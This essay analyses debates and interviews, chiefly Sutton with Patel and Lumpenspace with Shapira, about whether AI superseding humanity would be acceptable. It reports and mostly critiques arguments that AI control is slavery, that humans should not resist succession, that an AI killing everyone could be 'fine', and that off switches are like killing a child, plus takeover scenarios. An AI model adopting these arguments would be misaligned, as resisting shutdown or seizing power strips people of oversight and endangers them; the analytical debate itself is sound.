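Patel asked Sutton to set AI aside and think about future generations of humans, who will probably be more numerous and more capable than we are. Nazis were humans, he said, and if we thought the next generation would be Nazis, we'd be quite concerned about handing power to them. So accepting AIs as part of humanity wouldn't be enough to make us comfortable with their having power, particularly if they gained it quickly and we didn't fully understand them.

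Sutton answered that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states anyway. He added that much depends on how you feel about change. He said people who think the present is very good will be suspicious of change, but he thought the present was "pretty bad" and was open to change.

Neither remark addresses the point about Nazis. A person with no say over who governs can still care very much who does. Being unhappy with the present is a reason to take some risks, but not every risk. Someone in severe pain may agree to an operation that a healthy person would refuse, but will still want to know what it involves.

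Patel made the same objection by pointing out that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both change. A Russian in the 1900s who thought the tsar was ruining the country would have been wise to ask what kind of change was being offered. Patel wanted to understand the direction AI was taking and, as far as possible, alter it so that the change was "positive for humans".

From this point the argument shifted from what would happen to what should happen. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he wanted people to avoid a "feeling of entitlement", the belief that because we were here first, things should always go our way. He asked how much control a particular species on a particular planet should have over the future. He advised people to work on their own lives and families, and called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future evolve as they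 wanted, since others would want something else and there would be conflict. Some of this was still a claim about how much control is possible, but he would have had no reason to call such insistence aggressive if he had thought only that steering AI couldn't work.

The charge of aggression applies at least as well to the people building the machines. A laboratory that creates a superintelligence decides the future of billions of people who had no say in it. Asking the laboratory to make sure the system is safe first seems a smaller imposition.

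Patel's last comparison was with raising children. He said parents shouldn't plan for their son to become president and their daughter to run Intel, but they can try to give their children good values so that they use any power they get decently. He suggested doing the same for AI. Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" Patel didn't think so, but said we can still give children a good education, for example by teaching them to be honest and to refuse requests that seem harmful.

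Sutton largely accepted this. He said we might teach general principles, as we do with children, and added the condition that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point. He still expected the children to develop values that would seem strange to their parents and grandparents. Patel ended the conversation there.

The voluntary condition was Sutton's most significant concession, and Patel didn't follow it up. Machines that seized power would fail it. Grimes had made a similar point in 2023 when she objected that most people hadn't consented to what AI developers were doing. But the condition is hard to reconcile with Sutton's four steps. If nobody can stop succession, it will also happen to people who refuse it. And once the most intelligent machines hold the resources and power, people can opt out only if the machines let them. Patel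 could have asked what Sutton would want if most of humanity said no.

### What Sutton had said before

Patel never asked whether it would be bad if humans died out, but Sutton had already discussed the question in public. His slides contain much of what he told Patel, including the transition from the Age of Replicators to the Age of Design and the advice to lose one's "sense of entitlement". In them he projects that a computer will become the world champion at Go in 2025, so they date from before 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players.

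In the slides, though, Sutton described a future in which people lose their dominance but go on living and share power with AIs. He expected AIs to compete and cooperate with people, and wanted laws and institutions to make this go well, although "conventional humans will be less important". He objected to keeping AIs under control partly because he thought it was slavery and therefore wrong, and partly because he thought it would fail. He wrote that if we make superintelligent slaves, we will have superintelligent adversaries.

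Sutton considered a much worse case in a 2015 talk, quoted in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), in which "everything fails" and AI kills us all. He asked whether it was "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". The question comes close to successionism, but he was looking for consolation after a failure and doesn't seem to have been recommending the killing. His question is therefore at least partly consistent with what he told Patel, that people shouldn't have change forced on them.

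By 2023 he was more direct. In Toronto that June, he said humans should not resist the rise of AI and should celebrate its achievements as an extension of their own civilisation. He didn't want to free every AI system, and made an exception for self-driving vehicles. Rifat also says the speakers agreed that technological progress can look inevitable but history is full of unforeseen downturns, so culture and individual decisions can matter. If so, individual decisions might matter to succession too.

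In July, Sutton gave a keynote in Shanghai called "AI Succession". Jacobin reports that he said that month that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". The newsletter Turing Post quoted him saying that enhanced humans and then AIs would be our successors, and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way". In his fullest answer about extinction, he told Jacobin, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will" can go on "without meat humans".

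This is a clearer endorsement of succession than anything he told Patel. His condition is that the successors carry on something he values in us, but he didn't explain how anyone would check this. He mentioned consciousness almost as an afterthought, though a machine could easily have our intelligence and understanding without it.

Sutton continued to make the case in 2025. According to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*, he urged people at a Canadian conference a few months before the interview to meet AI with courage and pride, and said that philosophy was only his hobby. On 11 September he told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI was "exaggerated" and was being stoked by people who benefit from it, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He has also been a guest of Daniel Faggella, who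 coined "worthy successor". Faggella titled the episode *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and Sutton said much the same to Patel when discussing atom bombs and nation states.

### After the interview

In an October 2025 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, David A. Price used the name "cheerful apocalyptics" for people in AI who are untroubled by the thought of machines pushing humanity aside. He called theirs a niche position with influential believers. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* presents Sutton as their distinguished advocate, and Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes Price saying he first encountered such views in a repost of something Sutton had written. The label suits Sutton's remarks to Jacobin better than his conversation with Patel, in which he allowed that some outcomes would be bad and asked for change to be voluntary. Another response, *On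 Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, began as detailed coverage of the episode but, its author admits, turned largely into quoting Sutton and being astonished.

Sutton hasn't retreated from his position. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, *The future of AI*, he wrote that AI "can be viewed as" a stage the universe was bound to reach, and that on this view people should meet it with courage, pride and a sense of adventure. The phrase "can be viewed as" leaves the viewpoint optional, as he had told Patel it was, and the abstract gives no reason for pride to anyone who prefers to keep a human viewpoint.

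## What did Lumpenspace say in 2026 when he expected humans to be superseded?

Lumpenspace, an accelerationist who writes under that name on X and Substack, told Liron Shapira that there was perhaps a 30% chance of a future without biological humans, and that he was fine with humans being superseded. Sutton had urged people to think positively about a succession he thought they couldn't prevent, but Lumpenspace seemed impatient for it. When Shapira asked roughly what year it would happen, he said he had no idea, then added, "I hope not too late."

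The debate came out on 7 May 2026 and lasts 59 minutes, according to Play Podcasts' *Doom Debates!*. The two men recorded it after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 10 April (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026, *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested*). Both debaters condemned the attack. Shapira published a full transcript, with a few garbled words, in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*.

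Lumpenspace studied mathematics and linguistics in Italy, worked in finance and ran a temporary AI research lab in San Francisco. When Shapira asked whether he was on the same team as Beff Jezos, Verdon's alias, Lumpenspace said he was on "Team Intelligence". He didn't exactly disagree with Verdon, but he cared about intelligence and evolution and not much about thermodynamics.

### One forecast, two figures

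Shapira first put his own P(doom) at about 50% by 2050, defining doom as everybody being dead and the future being bad. Lumpenspace said his answer depended on the definition. His figure was close to zero if doom meant that nothing of value exists in the universe, but "might be close to 30 maybe" if it meant that no biological humans exist.

He had one forecast, which he counted in two ways.

| What the world contains | Lumpenspace's chance | Does Lumpenspace call it a loss? | Does Shapira? |
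|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | About 70% | No | No |
| No biological humans, but something of value | About 30% | No | It depends on the successors |
| Nothing of value | Close to zero | Yes | Yes |

Someone who shared all of Lumpenspace's expectations but considered the end of humanity a catastrophe in itself would have a P(doom) of 30%, and accelerationists would call them a doomer. Lumpenspace can report a P(doom) of roughly zero while expecting the same events.

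Shapira's 50% should be compared with Lumpenspace's near-zero figure, not his 30%, because Shapira's doom is the bottom row of the table. The dates differ as well. Lumpenspace thought 2050 was too soon and spoke of "two generations tops", which Shapira took to mean about 2100. If the 30% covers the years to 2100 and the risk is the same every year, only about 11% falls before 2050.

Shapira restated the 30% as a chance that biological humans would be "eliminated". Lumpenspace objected to the word and said they would be "superseded". Cars superseded horses, but horses still exist. If he meant the word in that sense, he was talking about displacement, which can happen while humans are still alive, and he seems to have thought it much more likely than 30%. He said that humans "will be" superseded, and he said yes when Shapira summed him up as thinking it likely within one to three generations.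 The summary published with the episode gives 30% as the chance of being superseded, which confuses displacement with elimination. He never gave a probability for displacement alone. He was also inconsistent about timing, since half an hour later he said he had "absolutely no estimate" of when superintelligence would arrive.

### "I do think it's fine"

In the same question, Shapira asked whether Lumpenspace saw this as "generally kind of fine and good". He said yes, because very few of the things he valued about humanity were things we share with monkeys.

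The reason is weaker than it sounds. Monkeys look after their young, play, and form friendships that last for years, and many people would count those among the things they value most. Even someone who cares only for mathematics and music needs grounds to expect that the machines will pursue either.

Shapira called himself a transhumanist, meaning someone who welcomes the use of technology to change or leave behind the human body. He said he could accept uploaded humans or other digital successors that didn't carry his genes, and he borrowed Faggella's phrase "worthy successor" for them. But he complained that people who accept such successors tend to accept too many kinds. He named the economist Robin Hanson, who regards AIs as our descendants, and said that such people end up endorsing whatever conquers everything in the next ten or twenty years, even if it is worth no more than a cancer.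 So both debaters could be content with a future without biological humans, but they disagreed over which successors to reject.

In 2026, Lumpenspace said he didn't care whether what came after humans was "a successor or worthy successor", because the universe would hold far more value than it does now, of a type we can't understand. But when Shapira asked whether he saw much value in a universe tiled with tiny paperclips, he answered, "Of course I don't". His endorsement therefore depended on the successor producing something of value, but he was certain that any machine capable of defeating us would do so, much as Verdon was certain that competition would produce conscious successors.

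It is less clear how much he was calling fine. Shapira asked whether Lumpenspace thought it would ultimately be fine if an AI with an interesting morality of its own killed all of us in a way we would think gruesome and immoral. Lumpenspace replied by talking about evolutionary history. Shapira asked what had been wrong with his description, and restated the view as being that we would think the outcome bad, but it's fine because past humans would have thought that we are bad. Lumpenspace said, "Yes. Yeah. I do think it's fine."

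The restated question doesn't mention killing, so Lumpenspace may have been approving of strange values and not of killing. But Shapira was referring back to a description that did include it, and Lumpenspace, who corrected Shapira's wording throughout the hour, didn't correct this. His essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* repeats a joke of Shapira's about "AI sex all day", so he probably wrote it after the debate. A reader of the essay commented that a self-aware AI would soon value itself above us in any conflict. Someone, evidently Lumpenspace, replied "Yes, of course" and said he didn't think peaceful coexistence was likely.

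### Would our ancestors have been horrified by us?

Lumpenspace distrusted our horror mainly because our ancestors would have felt the same about us. He said an Australopithecus, a small-brained relative of humans from millions of years ago, would have been terrified by a picture of a modern city or a museum. He was very happy that these creatures "didn't manage to align us", because otherwise there would be far more murder in the world, and instead we make art. He asked Shapira whether he would have liked the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, to have aligned us. It seemed "really, really mean" to him to hobble a mind capable of greater beauty just because we want to understand it.

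If earlier creatures would have recoiled from a world better than theirs, our recoiling from a description of the future is weak evidence that the future is bad. But this doesn't give us evidence that the future is good, because whoever ends up in charge will be glad that nobody stopped them. A paperclip machine that looked back on its history would be pleased that humans had failed to align it, though Lumpenspace thinks its universe would be worthless. So he needs another argument to show that our successors will be more like us than like the paperclip machine.

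Lumpenspace counts humans as an improvement on Australopithecus partly because we murder less. By that measure, a successor that killed eight billion people would be a step backwards, however good its art. He could reply that the successor's standards will replace ours, as ours replaced those of Australopithecus. But then he would have no grounds for calling the past worse, since he judged it by a standard that will also be replaced.

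Shapira answered that morality can change without breaking down. Some ancient societies would have executed gay people, and their members would be shocked that ours lets them marry. Yet Shapira thought that many of those people, given a full description of modern life, would say they disliked parts of it but that we were doing pretty well on the whole. He guessed that at least 20% of all humans who have ever lived would react that way. Lumpenspace asked whether people from the cultures that started ISIS felt no hostility towards us, and said he thought most past humans would be horrified.

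Both claims can be true, since a fifth could approve while the other four fifths are horrified. Nobody can run the survey, but 20% doesn't seem unreasonable. For most of history, parents could expect to bury a large share of their children, so a description of a world where nearly all children live would win many people over. Others would reject that world once they heard that their descendants had abandoned their gods. The result would also depend on who wrote the "full description" and whether it emphasized hospitals or nuclear weapons.

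The 20% is more useful as a test of the machines than as a statistic. A successor passes if a reasonable share of us, told everything about it, would say it was doing pretty well. Uploaded humans might pass, and a universe of paperclips would fail. We can't apply the test to Lumpenspace's preferred future, because he expects its value to be of a kind nobody could describe to us.

Lumpenspace replied that Shapira had picked judges who were too much like us. Shapira had suggested humans of 5,000 years ago as the fair comparison. Lumpenspace wanted to go back a million years or more, because people who warn about superintelligence often compare the gap between it and us to the gap between a human and an ant. He proposed flying a pterosaur around San Francisco and seeing how it liked the place. Shapira said that a pterosaur has no opinion about the future. He argued that our objections count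 for something that a rat's panic doesn't, because we can ask what the world will be like in 100 years.

Lumpenspace called it "an incredible coincidence" that the threshold for having a say should fall exactly at the human level. He also argued that if humans have crossed the only threshold that matters, superintelligence can't be so far above us. Shapira replied that a mind can be universal and still lose badly to a better one. An old phone and a supercomputer are both universal computers, because each can run any program the other can, given enough time and memory, but nobody would expect the phone to win a timed game of chess. I think Shapira wins this exchange. Our ability to reason about the future doesn't make us a match for a superintelligence, but it does make us the first species that can object to being replaced by more than reflex.

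Lumpenspace might still say that there are questions we can't grasp any more than rats can grasp ours. But this undermines his own position as well. He told Shapira that "we cannot predict how an ASI [artificial superintelligence] thinks" a few minutes after saying he knew its goals wouldn't be boring.

### Why would a superintelligence find paperclips boring?

The rest of his argument depended on his case that the machines will do something worthwhile. When Shapira suggested that the arc of intelligence bends towards morality, Lumpenspace said "no" seven times. He said he didn't know what morality a superintelligence would have, and that its universe might look horrible to us. He claimed to know only that it wouldn't be empty of value. His objection to the paperclips was "It's boring", which he didn't explain further.

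Shapira asked where the boredom would come from. If he wrote a program that could plot a strategy for anything and told it to pursue paperclips, without programming boredom into it, when in the next 20 years would it decide it had had enough? Lumpenspace said that Shapira was imagining a creature with godlike means and insect-like ends, and that such an agent would never exist. He argued that goals become more varied and more open to change as complexity increases, from a thermostat up to the primates. Somewhere around primates or crows, he said, animals start to examine their own goals and revise them, and the smartest people are also the most curious.

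Shapira pointed out that clever people often pick narrow goals. His example was Jiro, the Tokyo chef in the documentary *Jiro Dreams of Sushi*, who wants to make perfect sushi and presumably doesn't need his whole brain for it. Lumpenspace answered that smarter people do this less, and that you can't imagine the mathematician John von Neumann wanting to be the world's best at sudoku. Shapira agreed that there is some correlation. But von Neumann isn't a reassuring example, because he put a good deal of effort into developing the atomic and hydrogen bombs, and Lumpenspace would readily admit that interesting goals can kill people too.

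The evidence from animals is also weaker than he made it sound. All of it comes from brains that evolved on one planet. Shapira argued that AI comes from a very different process, in which engineers with money and foresight push towards what they want. If they want a machine that sticks to its instructions, they may train out the flexibility that Lumpenspace admires in crows. But Shapira's imaginary program is just as unlike a real AI as an animal brain is. Developers train a modern AI and then find out roughly what it is inclined to do, rather than typing in a goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes this point, and describes real neural networks as messy and unable to protect their goals perfectly from drifting.

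Late in the debate, Lumpenspace conceded that an AI could pursue an uninteresting goal, but said that a rival seeking intelligence for its own sake would beat it. This was a substantial retreat from his earlier claim that no such agent will exist. Shapira replied that an agent that wants only copies of itself, or paperclips, has every reason to become as intelligent as it can, because intelligence helps it win. It could keep clever sentries at the edge of its territory and a research department studying the nearest aliens, and still fill the whole interior with junk.

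Lumpenspace answered that becoming more intelligent changes what you want. He said evolution has always turned means into ends. For example, people have sex as a hobby and use contraception, although evolution gave them the desire because it led to children. This is a good example, but it supports Shapira at least as much. A powerful process shaped creatures towards one goal and produced creatures with another, which is what people who worry about AI training expect to happen. It is also not obvious that having sex for its own sake is a higher goal than having it to produce children.

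A second weakness of the competitive argument is that thinking uses energy. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and most animals have evolved only as much brain as they need to get by. One reader of *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* mentioned ants, which have done extremely well without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might outcompete a few brilliant ones. Someone replied in the comments that ants aren't competing with us to rule the universe, and that we could, whenever we liked, change their environment more than they could adapt to. That is true of ants, but simple machines that copied themselves across a galaxy might be harder to control.

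In the essay, he says the real crux is that an AI with a stupid goal may only have to win once, so the goal doesn't have to be the best long-run strategy. An AI that got far enough ahead could cripple every rival and then do as it pleased. He says this is certainly not impossible, but that the winner would still have to police its own descendants, repair itself and watch for threats forever, so it could never stop thinking. That would give the winner a reason to stay intelligent, but not a reason to give up a goal such as making paperclips.

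He defines doom as AI leaving a worthless universe, so his P(doom) is the 30% chance that biological humans are gone, multiplied by the chance that whatever replaced them has worthless goals. If "close to zero" means 1% or less, he is allowing at most about one chance in thirty that the replacements have worthless goals. If he allowed one chance in three, his P(doom) would be 10%. His argument from evolution is interesting and he may be right, but it can't support that much confidence.

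### Which orthogonality thesis?

By the end, Shapira and Lumpenspace agreed that they differed over the orthogonality thesis, which Shapira thought was true and Lumpenspace thought was false. But they were not quite arguing about the same claim. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible from the much stronger claim that we should expect hardly any relationship between them. It criticizes people for proving the first claim and then talking as if they had proved the second, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument warrants.

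In his essay, Lumpenspace grants that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, but he objects to treating it as the likely result of real training, competition and self-modification. That objection is compatible with Bostrom's thesis as most people define it. Shapira's estimate of 50% by 2050, however, requires it to be quite likely that the AIs companies build will have worthless goals. So the two of them were arguing about probabilities, although the label they chose made it sound like a question of logic.

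In the essay, Lumpenspace also says he would change his mind if increasingly capable models kept their literal training targets while their understanding of the world changed, or if agents seeking intelligence regularly lost to agents with narrow goals in complicated environments. Researchers could look for both. None of his conditions concerns whether the disappearance of humans would matter, which no experiment could settle.

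### What each side conceded

With about 12 minutes left, Shapira suggested that the cruxes were whether a superintelligence would pursue only interesting things and how powerful it could be. The second came up because the pair had just spent ten minutes on nanobots.

Lumpenspace had denied that an AI could secretly build a swarm of nanobots and kill everyone on Earth in the same second. He said that you can't store the position of every person in two atoms of carbon, and that a billion nanobots would need more radio spectrum than exists. He is right about the carbon atoms, but a mosquito finds people without carrying a map of them, and a list of all eight billion people's locations, to the nearest metre, would take up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on a phone. Shapira conceded "the same second" and proposed the same week instead. He added that viewers who didn't believe in nanobots could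 ignore them, since a superintelligence could take over with the technology of 2026 by understanding people and using the internet really well.

In these ten minutes, Lumpenspace was disputing one method of killing everyone, and his 30% didn't depend on it. Shapira kept asking whether chaos, radio, or energy supply would save humanity, and Lumpenspace kept replying that he had never said they would. "Humanity can die in other ways," he remarked. He later conceded that the radio spectrum wouldn't save us, and said that if superintelligence meant something that can eat a planet, it would certainly appear.

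Lumpenspace had therefore conceded much of what people who warn about AI have to prove. He accepted that machines would become vastly more intelligent than humans, that they might make a world we would find horrible, and that they could pursue worthless goals, at least until a rival beat them. Shapira had conceded that the future needn't be human, that some drift in values is acceptable, and that clever people tend to have more interesting goals. Neither of the cruxes Shapira listed was about whether it is good for AI to replace us, which is the question in the episode's subtitle. He said that he and Lumpenspace would both think it a real shame to use up the universe on copies and paperclips. Lumpenspace had also said he would be fine with a universe full of brilliant machines doing things no human would see the point of. That universe would probably fail Shapira's test, but they never went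 back to it.

Shapira admitted at the end that he hadn't pinned down exactly where they differed, and asked Lumpenspace for a closing statement that included what might change his mind. Lumpenspace said instead that Shapira was the one who wouldn't change, because he was "very much socially stuck", which Shapira resented. Lumpenspace then summed up by saying that an agent can't improve itself without limit and keep the same goal. Shapira disagreed, saying that if all he wanted was a billion-dollar mansion, he would improve himself into a better businessman than Jeff Bezos and then buy it.

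Lumpenspace said this might be entirely true of Shapira. He said Shapira's goal was to stop AI, and that whatever Shapira learned, he would only get better at stopping it. This was a dig, but if Lumpenspace believed it, he had described an intelligent agent that keeps learning and never changes its goal.

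## What brings the question out, and why do some debates never reach it?

Shapira asked Lumpenspace for his P(doom) and learned that he could accept a future without humans. To give a number, Lumpenspace had to say what he counted as doom, and Shapira then only had to ask whether he thought the outcome was fine. In the other recordings, the subject came up in different ways, sometimes very late.

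| Recording | Main subject | What drew out the statement | Who asked | When | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grimes and the e/acc founders, March 2023 | Frightening slogans and regulation | No question; she was explaining that having children had changed her mind | Nobody | Not known | Conditional endorsement, mostly in the past tense |
| Hotz and Yudkowsky, August 2023 | Speed of progress and cooperation between machines | Why wouldn't the machines kill humans later? | Patel, the moderator | 1:18:45 | Indifference |
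| Verdon and Leahy, February 2024 | Whether to ban any technology | Do you value anything besides growth? | Leahy, his opponent | From 39:26 | Nothing clear on human survival; he admitted to other values |
| Sutton and Patel, September 2025 | Whether language models lead to general intelligence | An invitation to explain his view of succession | Patel, the interviewer | About 53 minutes | Resignation, then conditional endorsement |
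| Verdon and Hsu, 2026 | Growth, energy and computing | What do you say to people who feel nothing could make up for the loss of humans? | Hsu, the host | Not known | Conditional endorsement |
| Lumpenspace and Shapira, May 2026 | The chance of catastrophe | What is your P(doom)? | Shapira, his opponent and host | First half hour | Conditional endorsement |

Hotz's debate with Leahy and Shapira's 2023 argument with the accelerationists are missing because there is no clear statement about replacement from either.

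### Getting past the forecast

Most of these statements came after someone stopped arguing about the forecast. While two people are still arguing about whether something will happen, they can put off saying whether they would mind. Patel accepted Sutton's four steps within two minutes, which left them little to discuss except how to feel about the result. Hotz had already granted that machines might eventually come for humans, so when Patel asked why they wouldn't, Hotz could no longer deny it and said it wasn't his problem.

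It also helped to have someone present who wasn't arguing for either side. Hotz and Yudkowsky had talked for 78 minutes about speed, nanobots and cooperation. Yudkowsky had good reason to stay on those subjects, because he was trying to show that people would die and Hotz kept denying it. Patel could ask about something else, but only about ten minutes of the debate remained, and he never found out whether Hotz would call those deaths a loss.

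Asking for a P(doom) brings the question out because "doom" already means something bad. A speaker who doesn't think the end of humanity is bad has to say so or give a misleading number. A debater could make the disagreement clearer by asking for the chance that no humans are alive in 2100, and then how much of that chance the speaker would call a catastrophe. If two people gave the same first figure, their second answers would show whether they disagreed about value. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would still have to say whether that outcome would be a catastrophe.

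Leahy's demand for a terminal value took much longer and produced less. Verdon eventually admitted that he cared about something besides growth, but that something could have been almost anything. Hsu got further in a few minutes because he named what would be lost.

People may not give a clear answer even when asked directly. David A. Price, who wrote the *Wall Street Journal* essay on "cheerful apocalyptics", asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton's reply, as Slashdot quotes it, began, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". Someone could agree with this and still think it monstrous to kill eight billion people, so the remark doesn't settle whether Sutton would be at peace with the killing.

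Children came up in several of these conversations, with opposite effects. Grimes thought of her own children as people whom machines might displace, and she sided with humans. Sutton compared machines to children, asking Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Most parents would be appalled because turning off a child means killing one. The comparison assumes that an AI has the same claim to life as a child, and people who want an off switch mostly doubt that it does.

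### When nobody disputes that extinction would be bad

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" in Toronto, according to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

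None of the four debaters seems to have disputed that human survival was worth having. Von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* (2023) sets out their positions on nine issues, including when superintelligence might arrive, whether it would seek power and whether taking the danger seriously does harm. All nine are questions of fact or policy. Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of most of the event, also contains no argument over whether extinction would be bad. Neither source is a transcript, and von Wendt openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, but that gave him good reason to mention any opponent who was content for humanity to end.

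LeCun and Mitchell both denied that the risk was serious, for different reasons. Mitchell thought superintelligence was nowhere in sight. LeCun thought it was possible, but that engineers would make it safe step by step, as they had with jet engines. He compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping us out, which, von Wendt recalled in the comments, Tegmark had put at one in 100 million. Someone who thinks the danger is that small has little reason to consider whether the outcome would be so terrible, and an opponent who, like Tegmark, puts it above 10% will naturally dispute the estimate.

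The organisers of the Munk Debate *Be it Resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat* (2023) left room for the value question without noticing. They described the fear as one of losing control of AIs whose goals are opposed to "our survival as a species". On stage, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, used Bostrom's definition, which covers the premature extinction of Earth's intelligent life and the permanent destruction of its potential for desirable future development. If happy, brilliant machines replaced us, our species would not have survived, but Earth would still have intelligent life, and its future might be very desirable. A successionist could therefore have voted against the motion while expecting every human to die. The debaters discussed whether killing 1% of humanity would count as existential, but not whether a good successor would make a difference.

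They came closest when they discussed whether intelligence is good in itself. LeCun thought that intelligence was generally beneficial, and someone replied that a more intelligent Hitler would have been worse. The example shows that intelligence can help people do more harm, but it leaves open whether a more intelligent successor would be worth more than we are. Lumpenspace later argued that it would be, but nobody seems to have asked LeCun about this.

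The debate's rules gave speakers no reason to ask whether humans should be replaced. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a few more for a rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of discussion. The audience voted on the motion before and after, and the side that gained votes won. A speaker against the motion who added that extinction might be fine anyway would probably have lost votes. Beforehand, 92% of the audience said they might change their minds, but support for the motion fell only from 67% to 64%. A change that small may mean nothing, especially since the voting system failed at the end and people sent in their final votes by email.

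Probability estimates also caused confusion. Von Wendt first listed 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was the chance of superhuman AI, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. Since even a sympathetic listener who had watched closely made this mistake, there is a case for requiring every debater to say which event an estimate refers to.

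In a 2026 debate moderated by Shapira, Yudkowsky and an anonymous AI lab director who goes by 47fucb4r8c69323 argued mostly about values, but their dispute was over what it is acceptable to say in public. The director, who had paid $10,000 for the event, opened by forfeiting, then spent most of the next 50 minutes arguing that Yudkowsky's warnings might lead someone to attack AI researchers. Yudkowsky condemned such violence several times.

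An AI-written summary of an automatic transcript includes no exchange about whether it would be bad for AI to replace humanity. This is weak evidence that none took place, since the summariser was looking for factual errors and might have missed a stray remark. The closest exchange in the summary is the director asking Yudkowsky whether his own work could cause AI to kill us all, which Yudkowsky didn't see as a significant possibility. Both assumed that AI killing everyone would be a disaster, and they argued over who might be to blame.

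The director also argued that the future is too unpredictable for anyone to be sure of doom. Yudkowsky replied that being unable to predict the winning lottery numbers doesn't give you an even chance of winning. Similarly, he may have no idea which strange goal a superintelligence will end up with and still be confident that it won't involve keeping people alive. His reply is sound if most possible goals leave no room for us, but it also depends on which outcomes count as good. Yudkowsky wants humans to be alive and free, and few outcomes include that. Many more would satisfy someone who wanted only an interesting universe, so a successionist could accept the analogy and still be optimistic.

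Shapira's next large debate left less room for questions of value than his hour with Lumpenspace. On 6 June 2026, at a conference in Berkeley, he took on a series of challengers from the audience (Shapira, 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*). He defended three claims for 15 minutes each: that godlike AI is coming soon, that we won't align the first such AIs, and that even if we did, the resulting balance between powers would be lethal. His first opponent argued that such an AI might need more power than there is on Earth, and that humans might already be close to the limit of intelligence. Someone who thought extinction was acceptable could have agreed with all three claims and had nothing to challenge.

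Debates about machine minds have the same limitation. Persona (2026), an online publication, released a debate called "Does AI Think?" on 5 October and two days later advertised another for 12 October in Washington, "Is 'Super-Intelligence' Intelligent?" Judging by their titles, both are about what the machines are. The answers would matter a great deal to a conditional endorser like the younger Grimes, who wanted her successors to be conscious, but people can debate them without discussing whether AI should replace humans.

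### When nobody minds a successor in principle

Yudkowsky discussed successors more directly in January 2026 with three people he had known for decades: Max More, a philosopher who thinks too much caution can itself be deadly; Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist and futurist; and Natasha Vita-More, a writer on transhumanism. In the late 1990s, all four were regulars on the Extropians mailing list, an early home of transhumanism, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). They spoke without a moderator at an online event run by the transhumanist organisation Humanity Plus.

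Yudkowsky and Sandberg's exchange began with the paperclip maximiser. Yudkowsky said that giving a machine many goals wouldn't make it safe, because "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you" would look to you like something with a single objective. Sandberg answered with evolution, according to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary with some quotations. He said that our ancestors were paperclip maximisers of a kind, simple cells that natural selection shaped only to copy their genes, and that natural selection "totally lost control" of humans. He suggested that AI might also escape its makers' goals and produce successors far richer than anyone intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is wonderful "but also pretty horrifying", and that he didn't want to bet on a blind process turning out well.

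Sandberg's point about what successors might be worth is compatible with Yudkowsky's point about the odds. A machine with a thousand unfriendly goals would be as dangerous to us as a machine with one, but it might fill the universe with something much better than paperclips. Yudkowsky objected to gambling on such successors, but he didn't deny that they could be worth having.

The comparison with evolution also leaves out who loses control. Natural selection lost control when humans invented contraception, but nobody was worse off for that, because natural selection isn't a person. If AI escapes human control, the losers are people. Sandberg's example shows that a runaway process can produce something wonderful, but it gives those people no reason to welcome the process, and Sandberg doesn't seem to have claimed that it did.

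Yudkowsky told the others, "I think we have factual predictive differences here, not value differences." Their arguments largely support this. Max More worried about people dying of old age, which AI might prevent, and about the tyranny that a ban might require. Sandberg thought that several layers of imperfect safeguards could be good enough, and favoured copying human brains into software. Yudkowsky liked that idea more than most. He imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploaded humans cautiously improving one of the group and checking the results, since many humans start out friendly and you can tell whether you have made them smarter. So he was willing to see the future go to minds without bodies, as long as they began as people.

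Vita-More described the group differently. "We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," she said, but "We're not aligned." She may only have meant that they had different opinions. She wanted people to consider the machines' preferences, and thought that being able to express preferences might be enough to give a machine moral standing. Someone who believes this will think that controlling an AI could wrong it, and so may differ in values from others on the call even if they all want humans to live.

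All four could accept successors of some kind, so the value question didn't cause a quarrel. The debaters in Toronto had avoided a quarrel because they all took human survival to be the aim. Neither group had to ask whether its agreement would hold in the hard case, where the successors are splendid and there are no people left. Afterwards the Mindplex reporter, who says he belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp", wrote that the future belongs to AI and that we should think of AIs as our "mind children". He also hoped for peaceful coexistence, so he accepted that humans would be displaced but not that they would disappear.

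### A meeting about replacement

In September 2025, Faggella held a symposium on the "worthy successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended and describes it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). She was invited on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Faggella had invited people to discuss the value question, so nobody had to draw it out.

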